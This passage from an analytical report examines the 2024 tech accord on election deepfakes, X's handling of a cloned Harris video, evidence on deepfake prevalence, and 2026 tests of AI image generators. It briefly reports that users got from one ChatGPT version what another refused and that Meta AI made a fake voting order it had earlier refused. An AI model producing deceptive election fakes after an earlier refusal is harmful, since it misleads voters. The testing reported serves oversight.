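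Less than two months after X sent that letter, its owner, Elon Musk, tested those policies by sharing a video that mimicked Kamala Harris's voice. He posted it on 26 July 2024 with the caption "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji, according to The Star's *A manipulated video shared by Musk mimics Harris' voice* (2024). The cloned voice called Harris "the ultimate diversity hire" over footage from her campaign advertisement. The conservative YouTuber Chris Kohls had posted the video first and labelled it a parody. Musk reposted it eight hours later without the label, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Shared Misleading AI Video of Vice President Kamala Harris* (2024). Quartz reported 14.4 million views for the labelled original and almost 130 million for Musk's post.

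X's rules banned synthetic media likely to deceive people and cause harm, but allowed parody if a clear disclaimer labelled it as such, as Leiden University's *Does Elon Musk have to abide by his own code of conduct* (2024) explains. Musk's post had neither a disclaimer nor a Community Note, the volunteer correction that X had described to Warner at greatest length. Contributors proposed several notes on the Friday night, but none was showing by Sunday afternoon, according to The Independent. By late Sunday, Musk had clarified what the video was, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*. He also posted that "parody is legal in America".

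Whether X broke the accord depends on whether the video was deceptive, because the signatories had also promised to protect satire. Platformer's *Welcome to the shitpost election* argued that anyone who watched the clip would see fairly quickly that it was a parody. The script supports this argument, since in it Harris insults herself and calls Biden senile. But many X users see only a few seconds of a video and the caption above it, and the label that would have been the easiest way for them to recognize the parody had been removed.

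The case against X is stronger under its own rules. The accord asked companies to respond in line with their own policies, and X's policy required a disclaimer even for parody. X knew about the post, since its owner had written it and its volunteers had flagged it. But X failed to enforce its policy, neither labelling nor removing the post for about two days while it was spreading. This was not a clear breach of the accord, because the satire defence was plausible and the accord let each company decide what response was appropriate. It does weaken a "met" rating based on the policy's wording. X gave no account of the episode in any of the three sets of reports. Its letter came before the video, it posted no September update, and it did not answer the December request.

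### Proposals for better checks

Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025), a critique published the same month as the Brennan Center's review, compared the accord's transparency terms with the Santa Clara Principles, a set of disclosure standards for social media companies. The principles list specific information a company should publish, including how often it enforces each policy and how accurate its automated decisions are, while the accord gives only general examples of what it might publish. Under the principles, X would have had to report how many posts it had acted on under its synthetic-media rule, and TikTok would have had to give an error rate alongside its 97 percent figure.

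Just Security also asked companies to give independent researchers better access to data. Meta had shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread, and X had made its data prohibitively expensive. This helps explain why the 2024 tests provide more evidence about toolmakers than about platforms. Anyone with an account can ask an image generator for a fake image of a candidate, but measuring what share of fakes a platform catches requires data that only the platform holds.

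The Brennan Center's main proposal was an independent audit. Signatories of any future accord would pay into a common fund, and a board of experts from universities and civil society would supervise the auditors. Pooling the money would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly auditor. Microsoft helped fund the Princeton study, which produced useful evidence about two other signatories but did not test Microsoft's own image generator. Nothing suggests that Microsoft influenced that choice, but an independent board could require that every signatory's product be included.

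Auditors would also need something definite to measure, so the Brennan Center paired the audit with detailed rules on what companies must report. An auditor of the 2024 accord could have confirmed that X had a policy on synthetic media, but there was no agreed standard for how quickly or how often X had to apply it.

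## What effect the accord had, and what was left of it by the 2026 midterms

Voters encountered far less deceptive AI content in 2024 than many people had feared. The signatories had hoped for this, but it is much harder to show that their accord contributed to it.

### How much deceptive AI content there was in 2024

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific organisation, made the widest count. It found 215 cases of election disinformation that used AI deepfakes across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, according to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*.

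*A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) found 231 deepfakes around the US presidential election alone. The researchers gathered 414 items from an incident database, fact-checkers and Google Alerts, then dropped those that were no longer online, came from outside the main social networks or fell outside May to December 2024. An item only had to show or refer to a political figure, even if it could not deceive anyone. This may explain why their total for one country exceeds the panel's total for 50.

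Of the 231 deepfakes, 149 appeared between 14 and 20 August, around the Democratic convention. The researchers recorded none on more than half the days in the period. They found no unusual surge just before the vote, when Microsoft's Brad Smith had expected the greatest danger. But these counts include only the fakes that somebody noticed, and one well-timed recording could do more harm than dozens of crude images.

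In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases in a worldwide database kept by the magazine WIRED. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams.

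Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during 2024's major elections (Clegg, 2024, *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections*). This figure leaves out any AI content that fact-checkers missed or never rated. The total also seems to include misinformation on every subject, which would make the share for political AI content look smaller.

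### Russian operations and the Romanian vote

Russian groups used AI, but their operations did not depend on it. Clegg wrote that generative AI had made the covert networks Meta found, including Russian ones, only incrementally more productive. He also said that the fake US election videos that US intelligence agencies linked to Russia appeared on X and Telegram rather than on Meta's apps. Of those two platforms, only X had signed the accord.

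Moldova faced a more sustained campaign of fakes. *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* (Frazier, 2025) describes a fake video of the country's pro-Western president endorsing a party friendly to Russia. An earlier fake, probably made by people tied to Russia, showed her banning a popular tea. She won re-election.

Romania had the most serious election crisis of 2024. In December its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu had unexpectedly won. The court cited the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign, but the intelligence files released before the ruling mainly described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid promotion. The accord covered little of this, because coordinated accounts can promote a candidate without deepfakes.

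### The case that company safeguards helped

Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, gives AI companies some of the credit for the quiet year. He argues that tools for making convincing fakes were widely available, yet the companies' reports indicate that people who tried to misuse them had little or no success in influencing the US elections. He wants legislators to make the companies' voluntary measures compulsory.

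Frazier's main examples are OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic monitored election use with Clio, an internal tool that sorts conversations into topics while hiding their details, and found that fewer than 1 percent of conversations with Claude touched on elections. Only a small proportion of those broke its rules. This is weak evidence about deepfakes, because Claude mainly produces text. Frazier acknowledges that deepfakes, including Russian ones, still spread widely, and that the companies' future leaders might drop the measures.

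Refused image requests are better evidence. In the month before the US election, Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Biden, Trump, Harris and their running mates, according to Clegg. OpenAI had reported more than 250,000 refusals over the same period. The blocks clearly worked on a large scale, but neither company said how many of the requests were for deceptive images. Many may have been for cartoons or birthday cards, and anyone who wanted a fake could try another tool.

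Company safeguards therefore probably prevented some deepfakes, but the dates suggest that the accord was often not the reason companies adopted them. Frazier notes that OpenAI published its election plan on 15 January 2024, a month before the Munich launch. Meta's disclosure rule for political advertisers also began that January.

### Other explanations

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that safeguards on AI tools made little difference because deception did not need AI. For each deceptive case in the WIRED database, they estimated that making something similar with a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, a US education group, which found that cheap fakes made without AI were seven times as common as AI-generated content in its record of misinformation about the US election.

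Their deeper argument is that the effect of fakes depends on demand for misinformation. People readily accept false claims that fit what they already believe, so a crude edit is often enough to persuade them, while even a realistic fake is unlikely to convince people who disagree with its message. More fakes therefore mostly compete for an audience that already has plenty of misinformation.

This argument is persuasive for partisan rumours but weaker for the voting instructions that the accord also covers, because a voter may have no political reason to doubt a false polling time. The cost estimates also treat each fake separately, although AI makes it much easier for one person to produce hundreds.

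*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation. It found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because hidden attacks carried legal and reputational risks. New laws may have added to those risks. The FCC banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within weeks of the fake Biden call, and sixteen states passed laws on AI, according to *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024).

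### Why nobody can isolate the accord's effect

Measuring the accord's effect would require comparing signatories with similar companies that had not signed. There were few of these, because most of the largest Western platforms and AI developers signed on the same day. The non-signatories that researchers tested had weaker safeguards, as Greene and colleagues found with StarryAI. But companies that already took election fakes seriously were probably more willing to sign, so the difference may have existed before the accord.

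Comparing the periods before and after the accord can't isolate its effect, because nobody had a baseline count of deepfakes from before it, and the technology, the laws and the elections themselves all changed during 2024. Stability AI's blocking rate did not jump until two weeks before the US vote, eight months after the company signed, which fits a response to the election better than a response to the accord.

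A company could also have said which measures it took only because of the accord. In his year-end review, Clegg cites the accord as an example of cooperation across the industry but does not credit it with any particular safeguard.

The accord's effect on disclosure is easier to trace. The accord gave Senator Warner a list of promises to ask about, and his letters received 20 public replies. The companies might have published some of that information anyway, but probably not in answer to the same questions.

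### After the commitments expired

The commitments expired at the end of 2024. In November 2024, the Munich Security Conference, which coordinated the signatories, brought some of them together with senior decision-makers in Rio de Janeiro. In February 2025, it held a roundtable with the Democracy and Culture Foundation, where 25 representatives of technology companies, governments, universities and civil society discussed the accord and the future of AI in elections. The conference's page on the accord mentions no renewal or new commitments.

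Later calls for action also suggest that the signatories did not renew the accord. In April 2026, Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology was urging platforms to renew their 2024 election commitments (The American Prospect, *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes*, 2026). That August, the Brennan Center's Lawrence Norden said that the accord's website seemed to have disappeared and that there had been no recent reporting on the promises (Hendrix, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, 2026). The site had carried the companies' September 2024 updates, so its loss made it harder to check what they had said.

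Norden thought a changed political environment had let many companies "off the hook". The federal government had also withdrawn much of its support for sharing information about election threats. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between federal agencies, states and industry had weakened before the midterms.

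Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its US fact-checking programme and rely on Community Notes, as X does. The accord had expired and had never required fact-checking, so this was not a breach. But the change left Meta without the US fact-checking ratings used for its "less than 1 percent" figure, so the company could not easily repeat that measurement in 2026.

### Warner's second set of letters

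On 16 March 2026, Sen. Mark Warner wrote to 17 companies, nine of them signatories: Adobe, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Snap and TikTok (through its US business). The others included Midjourney, Reddit and Elon Musk's xAI. A week earlier, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee had released AI-generated videos of a sitting senator and a Senate candidate, according to *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), from Warner's office.

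The letter called the accord and similar voluntary efforts "some of the only meaningful interventions" available before the midterms, although the accord had expired more than a year earlier. Warner also acknowledged that the best-known fakes of 2024 had little effect on the elections.

His requests went well beyond the accord:

- **Toolmakers** should require other firms that build on their models to attach provenance signals too. They should also share their detection methods with platforms and trusted news organisations, and set up rapid-response channels so that journalists could check suspicious files.
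- **Platforms** should screen uploads for provenance signals and keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules.
- **Both** should look for impersonation campaigns themselves and promptly contact the victims.

The difference is clearest on cooperation, where Warner asked platforms to start sharing information about harmful fakes instead of only exploring ways to do it. But unlike his 2024 letter, the new one had no questions or deadline. He only invited companies to make a public commitment.

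### What the companies promised for 2026

*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, June 2026) compares the companies' published plans. The table shows its findings on AI-made media.

| Company | Signed the accord? | Plans for the 2026 midterms | Measures on AI-made media |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Election statement | C2PA data and SynthID watermarks; a public tool for checking images |
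| Google | Yes | Updated elections page | SynthID watermarks; a YouTube tool that helps politicians find fakes of themselves |
| Anthropic | Yes | Election statement | None needed, as it offers no image, audio or video generators |
| Meta | Yes | Election statement | Labels for AI-made advertisements and posts; no details of safeguards on its own AI tools |
| Microsoft | Yes | No update found | Older commitments, including work on C2PA |
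| ElevenLabs and Snap | Yes | Election policies | Some safeguards |
| xAI | No | No clear election policy | None described |

OpenAI's use of Google's SynthID, which continued after the accord expired, is a good example of the cooperation the accord was meant to encourage. Microsoft's lack of an update is the most surprising, given its leading role in 2024. Bernard noted that companies had published several important statements later in the year in 2024, so a company that had published nothing by June might still do so before November.

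OpenAI and Anthropic devoted much of their statements to matters outside the accord, such as political bias and the accuracy of chatbots' answers about voting. That reflects how people had come to use their products, but it makes the statements a poor guide to whether the companies had kept up their work on deepfakes.

By then the law required part of what the accord had covered. From 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act required companies to put provenance data in images made with their AI tools. Norden told Hendrix that the act did not require companies to make this data readable by other companies' tools. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots were not looking for the data even after the act took effect.

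### The Brennan Center's tests in 2026

The Brennan Center tested six image generators in the spring of 2026 and again in October. In spring, all six produced convincing false election material, including pictures of apparent ballot fraud and a fake government memo. In October, the researchers found a significant safety improvement only at OpenAI. Google and Meta had made convincing fakes easier to create, and the remaining three had changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The Brennan Center published the October results in Ahmed and Doyle (2026), *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*.

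Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that ChatGPT, which had occasionally produced realistic fakes in response to prompts about election fraud, now answered them with cartoons. OpenAI had also fixed an inconsistency that let users get from one version of ChatGPT what another had refused. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, although an invisible one remained. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, but garbled some of the text.

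OpenAI, Google and Meta had all signed the accord. The Brennan Center's wider study also covered tools from two companies that had not signed it, Runway and xAI. None of the results amounted to a breach of the accord, because its commitments had expired almost two years earlier.

Many of the test images, such as one of an invented person stuffing a ballot box, would also have fallen outside the accord's definition. The fake executive order fits the definition more closely because it could mislead people about how they may vote, so Meta's change is the most relevant to what the signatories promised in 2024.

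OpenAI's improvement may also have been narrower than it looks. In late October NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that the company's new image generator produced images supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. The Brennan Center's prompts, by contrast, mostly concerned the voting process. In early 2024 OpenAI's tool had instead done better on candidates than on voting scenes. The tests used different prompts and models, so they do not prove a decline.

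### Warnings before the vote

Evidence about the platforms was still limited. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism and disinformation, reviewed six large platforms before the midterms. It found that they had moved some election work from professional fact-checkers and safety teams to automated systems and users, and had disclosed little about how their AI features worked, EconoTimes reported. By 26 October, NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms, with 57 percent of the appearances on X. The count does not show how many of the claims involved AI, so it cannot show whether X had become worse at handling deepfakes.

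DiMolfetta reported on 20 October that senior Democratic lawmakers wanted social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence and deceptive AI content (*Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*, 2026). The companies were still under pressure to protect the election on the eve of the vote (Dille, *Tech companies brace for AI-driven election misinformation*, 2026).

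The charge that the signatories backslid is well supported on public reporting, because the joint updates had stopped and no shared commitment had replaced them. The charge is less clear on technology, because Google and Meta had weakened some protections, but OpenAI had strengthened others and California had made provenance signals a legal requirement.
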